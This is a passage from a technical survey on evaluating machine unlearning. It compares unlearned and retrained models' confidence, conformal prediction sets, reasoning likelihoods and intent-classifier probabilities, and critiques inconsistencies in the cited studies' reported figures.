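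The standard for deep unlearning is a set of paths in the original model, and a retrained model might well fail it. If the company retrained without the documents that state Lena's diagnosis, the new model would still learn both supporting facts and could still infer that she had cancer. That model is correct by definition under the retraining standard, but it fails under deep unlearning. If an unlearned model no longer knows what Dr Osei treats, that loss is collateral forgetting under the retraining standard and part of the request under deep unlearning.

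## Confidence on items counted as forgotten: documents, images and mathematics answers

Most experiments on classifiers use a looser rule than Peleg and colleagues did, and count an item as forgotten if the model's top answer is wrong. Under this rule, a model that gives a deleted image's true label a probability of 0.42 and another label 0.55 gets the same result as a model that gives the true label 0.001. The probabilities distinguish the two models, but only a comparison with a retrained model can show which one is closer to the goal.

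### Documents: a confident second choice

Goel and Sridhar (2025), in *Delete and Retain*, removed whole topics from document classifiers. They used the 20 Newsgroups (20 topics), AG News (four topics) and DBpedia (14 topics) collections. Their method first makes a single curvature-based update like the one in influence unlearning. It then discards the output for the deleted topic and rescales the other probabilities to sum to one.

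The second step, rescaling, can by itself make a model confident, without any training. Suppose a document on the deleted topic has a probability of 0.90 for that topic and 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01 for three others. Rescaling the three others to sum to 1 raises them to 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10.

Goel and Sridhar measure confidence by the margin of a reference label $y$ over its strongest rival:

$$m(x;y)=p_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}p_j(x).$$

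A margin near 1 means the model assigns almost all the probability to $y$, and a negative margin means another label is more probable. In the example, the new top label has a margin of 0.50. For test documents on the deleted topic, the reference label was that topic before unlearning and the retrained model's prediction afterwards. Most margins were large and positive both before and after unlearning. The unlearned and retrained models predicted the same label for 88% to 90% of these documents, so the other 10% to 12% cannot have had positive margins after unlearning.

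Unlearning hardly changed the margins on retained topics, so it doesn't have to disturb confidence on retained data. On 20 Newsgroups, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test comparing the margins before and after unlearning gave $D=0.0056$ and $p=1.00$, which means the share of documents below any given margin moved by at most 0.56 percentage points. Accuracy on retained topics was also within a point of retraining on all three collections, while random labels lowered it by 10 or 11 points.

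This was an easy case, however. The classifier is a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which weight each word by how often it occurs in a document and how rare it is elsewhere. Unlearning cannot alter these features, whereas in a neural network all the labels share features that training can change. The loss is also convex, so a single curvature-based step can come close to the retrained solution. And as with whole image classes, there are no retained documents on the deleted topic to protect. If a retained document has a probability of 0.95 for its own topic and 0.01 for the deleted one, the 0.95 only moves to 0.96.

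The test is also limited because it compares the model with its earlier self instead of with the retrained model, and it would miss changes that cancel out, such as one document gaining as much confidence as another loses. The published update also has a sign error. If $g_c$ is the summed gradient of the deleted documents, the derivation leads to $\theta+H^{-1}g_c$, but the final formula subtracts the correction. As printed, the update would strengthen the deleted documents' influence, though the code may well have the right sign. Goel and Sridhar do not report what happens if they only discard the output, so it is hard to tell how much the update contributes.

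A model retrained without a class often confidently assigns items from that class to another one. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, removed the automobiles from CIFAR-10 and found that a retrained ResNet-18 mostly classified them as trucks. They trained a simple classifier to separate test images of trucks from those of other retained classes using only the network's truck logit, then applied it to the automobiles. It accepted 90.1% of them as trucks for the retrained network, but 76.7% after unlearning by fine-tuning, 35.2% after random labels, 17.1% after gradient ascent (GA) and 6.5% after SalUn. An attacker could use this difference to infer that a model had been trained on automobiles.

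Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, found that unlearned image classifiers were much less confident on images from the deleted class than on correctly classified retained images. Low confidence in the label given in place of the deleted one can be a sign of unlearning, even though it may look like forgetting, because a network that never saw the class might have been more confident.

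Rescaling is not enough to imitate retraining in these networks, because retrained networks favour similar classes more strongly than the rescaled probabilities do. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues therefore tilt the rescaled probabilities $\tilde p$ towards classes with a high similarity score $s_y$:

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{\tilde p(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta s_y}}{\sum_j \tilde p(j\mid x)\,e^{\beta s_j}} .$$

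With $\beta=2$ and similarities of 1, 0.5 and 0, the probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become 0.89, 0.09 and 0.02. Fine-tuning towards targets adjusted this way raised the share of automobiles accepted as trucks to 83.6%, closer to the result of retraining than any other method compared.

### Images: true labels among the plausible answers

After a random deletion, the model can still choose the true label, so a misclassified image can be a near miss. *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for these near misses with conformal prediction, which gives a set of labels instead of a single answer. The set is built to contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 95%.

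The method needs $n$ labelled calibration images that the model was not trained on. Each gets a score of one minus the probability of its true label. For a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines the threshold $\hat q$ as the score at rank $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the lowest. The prediction set for a new image is

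$$C(x)=\{y:\,1-p_y(x)\le\hat q\}.$$

Suppose nine calibration images have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90, and $\alpha=0.2$. The rank is $10\times0.8=8$, so $\hat q$ is the eighth-smallest score, 0.60, and the set contains every label with a probability of at least $1-0.60=0.40$. If the model gives a deleted image of an automobile a probability of 0.55 for truck and 0.42 for automobile, its answer is wrong, but the set contains both labels. If the probability for automobile were 0.10, the set would contain only truck.

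The guarantee comes from ranking. If a new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, so it is among the lowest eight with probability 0.8. This works for any model, because a poor one gets a higher threshold and larger sets. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a method could reach the required coverage by listing every label, so set size matters too.

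Shi and colleagues call it fake forgetting when a model misclassifies a deleted image but the image's prediction set still contains the true label. They propose reporting coverage, the share of images whose prediction set contains the true label; set size, the average number of labels per prediction set; and the conformal ratio (CR), which is coverage divided by set size. They take a lower CR on the forget set to mean stronger forgetting.

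The table shows results for a ResNet-18 after the deletion of 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images, with 95% sets and 2,000 calibration images. NegGrad+ is gradient difference applied to a classifier. All columns refer to the deleted images.

| Method | Misclassified | Of these, true label in set | Coverage | Set size | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 431 | 132 (30.6%) | 0.941 | 1.089 | 0.864 |
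| Fine-tuning | 192 | 112 (58.3%) | 0.994 | 1.008 | 0.986 |
| Random labels | 380 | 173 (45.5%) | 0.970 | 1.242 | 0.788 |
| SalUn | 185 | 117 (63.2%) | 0.987 | 1.132 | 0.872 |
| Gradient ascent | 30 | 2 (6.7%) | 0.994 | 1.002 | 0.994 |
| NegGrad+ | 435 | 115 (26.4%) | 0.934 | 1.068 | 0.875 |

Across twelve methods and two deletion sizes, the share of misclassified images with the true label still in the set ranged from about 6% to 68%. GA had one of the lowest shares, but only because it made just 30 errors. It still classified 99.4% of the deleted images correctly.

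The retrained model has a share of 30.6%, which rose to 57.3% when half the training set was deleted. It was not trained on these images, so its near misses are the ordinary errors of a model that has learned to recognize automobiles and trucks. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and do not attribute fake forgetting to the retrained model. They argue only that forget accuracy is unreliable for every method. A true label in the prediction set is therefore evidence of leftover memory only if it occurs more often than after retraining.

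Coverage on the forget set is a clearer test. To a retrained model, randomly deleted images and calibration images are both new examples from the same source, so its coverage should be close to 95%, and it was 94.1%. Fine-tuning and GA reached 99.4%, which suggests that their models still respond to many deleted images as they do to training images. Shi and colleagues note that the coverage guarantee may not hold after unlearning, because the deleted images may no longer behave like calibration images. Coverage above 95% is useful as a sign of this difference.

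The exact values need some caution. For 80 misclassified images, the fine-tuned model's prediction sets left out the true label, so its coverage in that run cannot have exceeded 98.4%, which is hard to reconcile with the reported 99.4%. On another dataset, NegGrad+ has a reported coverage of 0.999 and an average set size of 0.949. This is impossible, because a set that covers the true label contains at least one label, so the average size cannot be lower than the coverage.

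CR combines coverage and set size, so it can hide differences in each. SalUn has the CR closest to retraining in the table, at 0.872 against 0.864, but its sets missed only 1.3% of the true labels, compared with 5.9% after retraining. Its sets were also larger, which nearly cancelled the difference in coverage. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, unlearning with random labels produced sets of 17.9 labels on average, with coverage of 96.9%. The CR was 0.054, against 0.503 for retraining. Shi and colleagues suggest treating a lower CR as better when the goal is to remove bias or outdated information. By that criterion this is very strong forgetting, although the model, while unsure, still almost always included the true label in its sets.

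Perfect coverage can also accompany opposite results, as it did in two experiments by Shi and colleagues. When they used a worst-case forget set, the retrained model still classified every deleted image correctly, and each prediction set contained exactly one label. When they deleted a subclass from a dataset with 20 broad labels, the retrained model misclassified 97.6% of the deleted images, and each set contained all 20 labels. Coverage and set size are therefore more useful separately than as a ratio.

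Alkhatib, Jamal and Tay (2025), in *Conformal Unlearning*, found something similar when they deleted groups of related images from CIFAR-100. Retraining lowered accuracy on these images by more than 40%, but the retrained model's prediction sets, which averaged about 20 of the 100 labels, still usually contained the true one. They therefore stop using the retrained model as the reference and instead require the sets to exclude the true label. Their coverage measure counts only sets up to a fixed size, so that large sets don't inflate the score. The requirement suits a developer who wants to remove a category permanently, but Alkhatib and colleagues accept that it makes little sense for someone withdrawing a few photographs, because a model that generalises well will include the true labels of those images in its sets anyway.

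### Pushing the true label out of the set

Shi and colleagues turn their test into a training loss called CPU (Conformal Prediction Unlearning). With $\bar q$ the threshold and $S(x,y)=1-p_y(x)$ the score, each deleted image contributes

$$L_{\text{CPU}}=\max\{\bar q-S(x,y),\,-\Delta\},\qquad \Delta=0.01 .$$

They add this term to an existing method's loss with a weight $\lambda$, and recompute $\bar q$ every epoch on calibration images held out of the final evaluation. In the earlier example, the automobile with probability 0.42 has a score of 0.58 and a loss of $0.60-0.58=0.02$. Unlike GA, which has no stopping point, this loss lowers the probability only until it reaches 0.39, just below the 0.40 needed for a place in the set.

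The loss helps methods that forget too little. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning alone misclassified 3.8% of the deleted images, while retraining misclassified 8.6%. Adding CPU narrowed this gap from 4.8 points to 0.7, and on Tiny ImageNet the gap fell from 7.8 points to 0.9. Test and retained accuracy stayed fairly stable, and a fine-tuning run on CIFAR-10 lengthened from 6.3 minutes to 6.8.

But the loss aims to exclude every true label, whereas retraining keeps about 94% of them in the sets. Matching retraining on accuracy therefore depends on choosing the right $\lambda$, and the other metrics may still not match. With SFRon, a method that adjusts its updates to protect retained data, CPU at $\lambda=1$ reduced the accuracy gap from 3.8 points to 0.3 but increased the CR gap from 0.025 to 0.054. Shi and colleagues also added CPU to retraining, which doubled the share of misclassified deleted images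 to 17.7%. The resulting model is no longer a retrained one, because it was trained on the deleted images to misclassify them. On the worst-case forget set, where the retrained model classifies every image correctly, excluding any true label would move a model away from that reference.

### Mathematics: a likelier answer that the model no longer reaches

A model writes many tokens of a mathematics solution before it gives the answer, so its confidence in the solution can change differently from its confidence in the answer. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, observed this in an experiment on removing reasoning skills acquired through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR rewards a model when a program confirms its final answer.

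The first model is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fine-tuned on 2,048 worked examples from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The second is the same fine-tuned model after RLVR on the same data. They scored 191 and 188 out of 256 on GSM8K, so a difference in ability is less likely to explain other differences between them. The forget set contains 150 problems in geometry, number theory, and counting and probability from MATH, a harder collection. The retained problems are 200 from MATH's other categories, plus the GSM8K test problems.

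Zhou and colleagues compared GA on all parameters with a restricted version, MAST, that changes only some of the model's attention matrices. It ranks each matrix $t$ by

$$s_t=\rho_t\,\log\bigl(1+\lVert\Delta_t\rVert_F^2\bigr)\,\bigl(1+|c_t|\bigr).$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the change that RLVR made to the matrix, and $\rho_t$ is the share of that change outside the original matrix's main directions. The cosine $c_t$ measures how closely the change lines up with the forget gradient. GA updates the top 96 of 112 matrices and leaves everything else fixed. The table gives the number of problems solved.

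| Model | GSM8K (of 256) | Forget set (of 150) | Retained MATH (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any fine-tuning | 124 | 34 | 58 |
| After fine-tuning | 191 | 43 | 79 |
| After RLVR | 188 | 45 | 77 |
| GA, all parameters | 172 | 22 | 56 |
| Restricted GA | 190 | 37 | 76 |
| Restricted GA, doubled learning rate | 182 | 28 | 71 |

Zhou and colleagues also measured changes in the log-probability of the reference text on the forget set. GA on all parameters lowered the log-probability of the worked solution by 0.143 per token and raised that of the final answer by 0.975 per token. The restricted update changed them by $-0.0117$ and $+0.078$, respectively. Both models solved fewer of the forget problems, although the correct answer string had become more likely.

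Small changes per token add up over a long solution. A decrease of 0.143 in natural log-probability makes each token about 13% less likely, but over 200 tokens the decrease totals 28.6, which makes that exact solution more than a trillion times less likely. The restricted update makes it about ten times less likely. For a three-token answer, an increase of 0.975 per token makes the string about 19 times more likely.

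These changes are compatible with lower accuracy because a likelihood test and a written answer use different contexts. If $q$ is a question, $a$ the correct answer and $s$ a possible solution, then

$$P(a\mid q)=\sum_s P(s\mid q)\,P(a\mid q,s).$$

A test that supplies the reference solution $s^*$ measures only $P(a\mid q,s^*)$, but a model answering without it must first find a solution. Suppose that before unlearning, a model assigns a probability of 0.55 to the right method and, once that method is written out, 0.60 to the right answer. After unlearning, these probabilities are 0.45 and 0.65. Zhou and colleagues evaluated the models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, so a model like this could switch to a wrong method and reach a wrong answer. The likelihood test would still record an improvement from 0.60 to 0.65.

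This explanation assumes that the correct solution precedes the answer during scoring, which Zhou and colleagues do not specify. If the answer directly follows the question instead, GA makes the usual opening of a solution less likely, and some of the probability it removes may go to short replies that state an answer at once. The increase might also come from the tokens that format the answer, since one large change can dominate an average over so few tokens. It would help to measure the likelihood of wrong answers in the same format. If it rose just as much, the model would not have become more confident in the correct number.

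In all eight problems that the restricted model stopped solving, the solution became less likely but the answer did not. The average over the whole forget set showed the same pattern, so these eight problems do not establish that the less likely solutions caused the errors. The same measurements on the 37 problems that the model still solved would be a useful control.

### What happened to the retained problems

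After GA on all parameters, the model solved 21 fewer of the 77 retained MATH problems and 16 fewer GSM8K problems. After the restricted update, it solved one fewer MATH problem and two more GSM8K problems. The 95% confidence interval for the restricted update's effect on retained MATH runs from a 5-point loss to a 4-point gain, so the data do not rule out moderate damage. The two methods differed little on MMLU, where the model scored 38.1% before unlearning, 37.7% after the restricted update and 37.6% after full GA.

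Part of the restricted update's advantage comes from forgetting less. With the learning rate doubled, it removed 17 forget problems and lost six retained MATH problems and six on GSM8K. Full GA removed 23 but lost 21 and 16, so the restricted update still looks clearly better. A second model, Qwen3-1.7B, allows a closer comparison because the two methods forgot similar amounts. The number of forget problems solved fell from 41 to 33 with full GA and to 32 with the restricted update. Full GA reduced retained MATH from 74 to 46 and GSM8K from 171 to 143. The restricted update protected GSM8K well, with 176 solved, but retained MATH still fell to 57.

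The ranking itself probably contributes less than leaving most other parameters unchanged. When Zhou and colleagues updated 96 randomly chosen attention matrices instead, the first model still solved between 182 and 186 GSM8K problems, compared with 190 with the ranked set and 172 with full GA.

The target is also questionable. RLVR raised the forget-set score by only two problems, from 43 to 45. The natural reference for undoing RLVR is the model before it, which scored 43, so a score of 37 already means losing skills that the model had earlier. Full GA lowered the score to 22, fewer problems than the original model solved before any fine-tuning.

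*Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes the opposite mismatch in models that reason about images. Unlearning can change the final answer while the written reasoning still reconstructs the forgotten fact. A test that checks only the final answer would therefore count the fact as forgotten.

Measuring confidence as well as accuracy is most informative for a classifier, because researchers can compare the probability of every label with the retrained model's. They can misinterpret the results if they treat any probability remaining on the true label as leftover memory, since the retrained model often gives that label some probability too. For a model that writes out its reasoning, the likelihood of a reference answer can rise even as the model stops reaching that answer, so researchers also need to have it solve the problem and check both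 the reasoning and the result.

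## Intent classifiers: probabilities compared with those of a retrained model

An intent classifier predicts what a customer wants based on their message, such as activating a card or disputing a fee. Wu and Lim (2026), in *DecisionUnlearn-Bench*, fine-tuned language models for this task, unlearned some of the training messages, and compared the probabilities the models gave each possible intent with those of retrained models. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) had already scored unlearning by the distance between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions. Wu and Lim added a limit on how much calibration may worsen. They also varied the number and wording of the options, both of which changed the retrained model's answers.

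Most of their experiments use BANKING77, a dataset of 13,083 customer service messages about banking from *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020). It has 77 intents, many of them close in meaning. The other dataset, CLINC150, comes from *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* by Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019). It has 150 intents in ten domains and an extra option for messages that fit none of them. The classifier assigns a probability to each option on a list of names and descriptions. A deleted intent stays on the list, so a retrained model can still choose it despite having seen no training examples of it.

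### Distance and progress

The distance between two models on one message is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their probabilities, as in the JensUn++ losses. With base-2 logarithms it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no option. For a model $M$ and a set of messages $V$, Wu and Lim average this distance to the retrained model, then define progress $P$ as the share of the full model's distance that unlearning has removed:

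$$d(M)=\frac1{|V|}\sum_{x\in V}\mathrm{JS}_2\bigl(p_M(x),\,p_{\text{retrain}}(x)\bigr),\qquad P=1-\frac{d(U)}{d(\text{full})}.$$

Progress is 0 for the full model, 1 for a perfect match with the retrained model, and negative if unlearning moves the model further from the retrained one. Wu and Lim compute progress once on the deleted training messages and once on new messages with the deleted intents.

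As an invented case, suppose a customer writes that her card has not come, and the developer has deleted the intent "card arrival". There are three options:

| Model | Card arrival (deleted) | Delivery estimate | Lost card | Distance | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Retrained | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Unlearned A | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.031 | 0.90 |
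| Unlearned B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.180 | 0.39 |

Model A's progress is $1-0.031/0.297=0.90$, but forget accuracy would count it as a failure because its top answer is still the deleted intent. The same measure would count Model B as a success. Model B removed exactly as much probability from the deleted intent as retraining did, but moved most of it to the wrong option.

Progress is only informative if the retrained model differs measurably from the full model. Across 20 language models, the median distance between the two was 0.035 after deleting a random 5% of messages, 0.150 after deleting clusters of similar messages within some intents, and 0.477 after deleting four whole intents. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model used in most of the experiments, the distance after the 5% deletion was at most about twice that between two full models trained on the same data with different random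 seeds. Progress is unstable when divided by such a small distance, and one run scored −10.34. Wu and Lim therefore used the 5% deletion only in early trials and mainly compare methods on deletions of whole intents.

### Calibration as a pass condition

A method also has to leave the retained intents alone. A run passes only if, on messages with retained intents,

$$\mathrm{Acc}(U)\ge\mathrm{Acc}(\text{full})-0.02\quad\text{and}\quad\mathrm{ECE}(U)\le\mathrm{ECE}(\text{full})+0.02 .$$

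ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The reference here is the full model, which had a retained accuracy of 93.7% and an ECE of 0.026 in the main experiment. ECE could therefore rise by three quarters and still pass.

Wu and Lim call a run "accepted" if it passes and reduces the distance to the retrained model, with 95% confidence, on both the deleted and the new messages. They set no minimum for the reduction, so one run of RMU, the activation-based method from the topic-removal tests, was accepted after reducing a distance of 0.608 by 0.002.

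Applying the ECE limit only to retained intents makes sense because ECE is hard to interpret on deleted ones. *Source Models Leak What They Shouldn't* (2026) reports that unlearning left an image model's ECE low on retained classes but raised it substantially on forgotten ones, and describes the model as having become uncertain about the forgotten classes. But if a model gets nearly every forgotten image wrong, its ECE on them is roughly its average confidence. A high ECE would then mean that the model is confident in its wrong answers, which may also be true of a retrained model.

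### Four methods in nine runs each

The first three numerical columns of the table come from a single run with Qwen3.5-0.8B. The last two cover nine runs per method, using three random seeds and three groups of four deleted intents. The gain is the reduction in distance on the deleted messages. The KL version of gradient difference penalises divergence from a reference distribution on retained data. Uniformization is a control that, judging by its name, pushes the probabilities for deleted messages towards a uniform distribution.

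| Method | Progress, deleted / new messages | Change in retained accuracy (points) | Change in retained ECE | Average gain, nine runs | Runs that failed the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.59 / 0.57 | −0.1 | +0.001 | 0.337 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 / 0.49 | −0.1 | +0.013 | 0.114 | 6 |
| Gradient difference | 0.45 / 0.42 | +0.2 | +0.011 | 0.187 | 5 |
| NPO | 0.39 / 0.36 | +0.2 | +0.003 | 0.168 | 2 |
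| Gradient difference, KL version | 0.31 / 0.28 | −2.1 | +0.035 | – | – |
| Uniformization | 0.26 / 0.21 | +0.2 | +0.046 | – | – |

SimNPO passed in all nine runs. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell in five of them and never rose by more than 0.010. Gradient difference and NPO had reliable gains but did not pass in every run. Gradient ascent (GA) looked almost as good as SimNPO in the first run, but its average gain over all nine was not reliably above zero. In two of the three runs on the third group of intents, it moved the model's probabilities further from the retrained model's.

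All 13 failures were calibration failures. Retained accuracy never dropped by more than 1.6 points in these runs, so an evaluation that checked only accuracy would have passed them all. In nine of the runs, ECE rose by only 0.022 to 0.034, and a slightly looser limit would have passed them. Wu and Lim do not state how they binned the predictions, and different bins could change whether some of these nine pass. The other four failures were clear, with ECE increases of 0.115 to 0.609, and all occurred on the third group of intents.

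The increase of 0.609 came from GA, which raised retained ECE to 0.638 while accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The model must have become underconfident. In a bin with accuracy $a$, overconfidence can produce a gap of at most $1-a$, so its total contribution to ECE cannot exceed the model's error rate. If accuracy was about 93%, as in the first group, overconfidence accounts for at most 0.07 of the ECE and underconfidence for at least 0.57. Average confidence would then be between 0.29 and 0.43. A bank that forwards messages to staff whenever the classifier's confidence is below 0.5 would probably forward most of them, even though the classifier still picks the right intent for the great majority.

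Uniformization gives two more examples, both with Qwen3.5-0.8B. When Wu and Lim used it with default settings to remove ten clusters of messages, retained accuracy fell by 0.8 points while ECE rose from 0.028 to 0.181. That run would have failed anyway because it also more than tripled the distance to the retrained model. In the run from the table, which removed four whole intents, accuracy rose by 0.2 points and ECE by 0.046. That model moved closer to the retrained one and failed only because of its calibration.

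These results depend heavily on settings. With other settings, Uniformization removed the same ten clusters while lowering ECE by 0.012, and the KL version of gradient difference reached a progress of 0.48 on the four intents with no loss of accuracy or calibration. A method that fails in the table may therefore do well after more tuning.

### Temperature scaling

If unlearning changes only the confidence and leaves the answers intact, it might seem easy to repair. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number $T$ before the softmax:

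$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) explains that accuracy stays the same because the order of the options doesn't change. For logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the top probability is 0.61 at $T=1$ and 0.43 at $T=2$. In 2017, Guo and colleagues recommended temperature scaling as the simplest and often the most effective way to correct miscalibrated networks.

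Temperature scaling helps some models more than others. Wang and colleagues used it to make confidence a better measure of what a model knows before unlearning. For Qwen3.5-27B, they fitted a temperature of 1.6, which reduced ECE on separate test facts from 0.144 to 0.062. For Gemma4-31B-Base, a temperature of 1.3 reduced it only from 0.077 to 0.075.

Wu and Lim ran temperature scaling as a control in two CLINC150 experiments. Retained accuracy did not change and ECE rose by 0.002 and 0.003, so there is no sign that scaling repaired calibration. They do not explain how they chose the temperature, and they apparently applied it to the full model, because retained accuracy was identical to the full model's. If so, the control tests whether a change in confidence alone can pass for unlearning, rather than whether scaling can repair calibration. It can pass to a small extent, since both runs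 met the conditions for acceptance, with progress of 0.07 and 0.05 on the deleted messages, even though the model's top answer to every message was unchanged.

Nobody in these experiments tried to repair a badly underconfident model, such as the one GA produced. A temperature below 1 would probably lower its ECE on retained messages, but it would also apply to messages with deleted intents. In the invented case, $T=0.5$ squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Model A's probability for the deleted intent would rise from 0.50 to 0.58, further from the retrained model's 0.30. A developer would need to check the distance from the retrained model's probabilities again after the repair.

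### SimNPO on other models

Wu and Lim took the SimNPO settings they chose for Qwen3.5-0.8B and applied them unchanged to 19 other models of up to 9 billion parameters. Including the original, 19 of the 20 model configurations were accepted. The exception was Qwen3-4B, whose gain on new messages was too small to distinguish from zero. Progress on the deleted messages ranged from 0.20 to 0.63, with a median of 0.46, and ECE never rose by more than 0.016.

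All 20 runs used the same seed and the same group of intents. With a second seed, progress fell from 0.55 to 0.17 for Apertus-8B, from 0.54 to 0.14 for Qwen3.5-9B, from 0.34 to 0.04 for OLMo-3-7B and from 0.28 to −0.18 for Qwen3-4B. Only Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model with tuned settings, stayed about the same, at 0.55 compared with 0.59. SimNPO protected accuracy and calibration on the retained intents in all of these runs, so the second seed mainly affected how well the models forgot.

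The confidence intervals used to decide what counts as "accepted" also come from resampling the deleted messages, even though those messages belong to only four intents. For Apertus-8B with the second seed, this gives an interval of 0.10 to 0.23 for progress, while resampling intents gives −0.33 to 0.61.

### Where the removed probability went

A method can remove the right amount of probability and still send it to the wrong place, as model B did. To measure the amount separately, let $m_M(x)$ be the total probability that model $M$ gives to the deleted intents. The suppression ratio compares the amount that unlearning removes with the amount that retraining removes:

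$$s=\frac{\sum_x\,[m_{\text{full}}(x)-m_U(x)]}{\sum_x\,[m_{\text{full}}(x)-m_{\text{retrain}}(x)]} .$$

In the invented case, $s$ is 0.67 for model A and 1 for model B. Wu and Lim looked for settings that gave different methods a similar $s$ on development data, then tested those settings on BANKING77. There, $s$ was 0.78 for SimNPO, 0.72 for RMU and 0.68 for GA. Progress was 0.56 for SimNPO and 0.55 for GA, but only 0.04 for RMU. RMU removed about as much probability from the deleted intents as the other two, yet it ended almost as far from the retrained model as the full model was.

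To see where the probability went, they compared two changes for each message, $\Delta_U=p_U-p_{\text{full}}$ from unlearning and $\Delta_{\text{retrain}}=p_{\text{retrain}}-p_{\text{full}}$ from retraining. The first splits into a part in the direction of the second and a remainder:

$$\Delta_U=a\,\Delta_{\text{retrain}}+r,\qquad a=\frac{\langle\Delta_U,\Delta_{\text{retrain}}\rangle}{\lVert\Delta_{\text{retrain}}\rVert^2} .$$

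A perfect match has $a=1$ and $r=0$. Averaged over messages, $a$ was 0.67 for SimNPO, 0.62 for GA and 0.40 for RMU. The remainder, relative to the size of the retraining shift, was 0.36 for both SimNPO and RMU and 0.32 for GA.

Wu and Lim do not report which options gained probability, but a simple case suggests that RMU spread it over many options. Suppose retraining moves 0.6 from the deleted intent to one other option. A model that removes the same 0.6 but spreads it thinly over dozens of options has $a=0.5$ and a relative remainder of 0.5. If it gives the whole 0.6 to a single wrong option, $a$ is still 0.5, but the remainder is 0.87. RMU removed only 72% as much as retraining, which lowers the expected $a$ to 0.36 in both cases and the expected remainder to 0.36 for thin spreading and 0.62 for a single wrong option. RMU's actual $a$ of 0.40 and remainder of 0.36 are much closer to thin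 spreading. These are averages over many messages, so the match is only suggestive. The squeezing effect described earlier, in which a runner-up takes most of the removed probability, would give different values.

Stronger unlearning doesn't necessarily help either. On CLINC150, three SimNPO settings with $s$ near 1 on development data had ratios of 1.93, 1.61 and 1.18 on the test messages, so they had removed more than retraining would. Their progress was −0.39, −0.17 and 0.17, respectively.

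### Why the target moves

A model retrained without any "card arrival" messages can still match the words of a message to the name of an option. For example, *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) includes the BANKING77 message "My physical card is not working", which is labeled "card not working". Large models can make such matches without training on the task. In *RuleChef* (2026), a directly prompted Kimi-K2-Instruct classified over 98% of 200 BANKING77 messages correctly, though the messages covered only 25 of the intents.

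The retrained versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B recognised between 21% and 32% of the deleted BANKING77 messages. Larger models generally recognised more. On the same group of intents, the figure was 39% for Apertus-8B, 48% for Qwen3.5-9B and 58% for Qwen3-4B. The right target for forget accuracy therefore depends on the model.

Wu and Lim then replaced all names and descriptions with meaningless codes and trained new full and retrained models. The full models correctly classified at least 95% of the messages to be deleted, while the retrained models classified none of them correctly. Random guessing would get about one in 77 right, so the retrained models did worse than chance. They had probably learned from the other 73 intents that the codes for the four deleted intents are never the answer. They gave those four codes less than 0.2% of the probability in total, whereas an even spread would give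 them 5%.

With codes, zero is the right target for forget accuracy, but using them didn't consistently make unlearning easier. On the first group of intents, SimNPO's progress rose from 0.59 to 0.61 with one seed and from 0.55 to 0.60 with another. On the second group, it fell from 0.70 to 0.45 and from 0.47 to 0.40.

The target also depends on the options offered alongside the deleted intents. Wu and Lim tested this by cutting the list from 77 options to 12 without changing the trained models. The shorter list contained the four deleted intents and eight retained ones, which were either the closest in meaning to the deleted intents or chosen at random. The table shows results for the deleted messages in the first group.

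| Labels | Options offered | Retrained model's accuracy | Distance, full to retrained | SimNPO's progress | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | All 77 | 26.9% | 0.608 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Names | 12, similar | 46.0% | 0.438 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Names | 12, random | 79.9% | 0.148 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Codes | All 77 | 0.0% | 0.943 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Codes | 12, similar | 1.6% | 0.464 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
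| Codes | 12, random | 0.0% | 0.583 | 0.12 | 0.51 |

When the alternative options were chosen at random, the retrained model correctly classified 80% of the messages for which it lacked the corresponding training data, because an option about exchange rates is an unlikely match for a message about a missing card.

Progress can be misleading when the full model is already close to the retrained one. With names, progress is lowest for the random alternatives, even though the unlearned model ends up closest to the retrained one there, because there was little distance to remove. With codes, the low progress does reflect a poor match. SimNPO removed 61% of the distance on the full list but none on the list of similar options. Its apparent success therefore depended on having all 77 options available, and a developer who later shortened the list would lose the benefit without changing the model.

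### Relearning, CLINC150 and other limits

Wu and Lim also trained some models again on 1, 5 or 20 deleted messages per intent. Before this relearning, the SimNPO version of Apertus-8B gave the correct deleted intent an average probability of 0.33, below the retrained model's 0.43. It then recovered faster than the retrained model and had a higher average probability over the course of relearning in all six settings. Some trace of the deleted data may have survived, but this result comes from one trained copy of the model. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, the advantage was no greater than when both models had to learn a swapped label for a retained intent.

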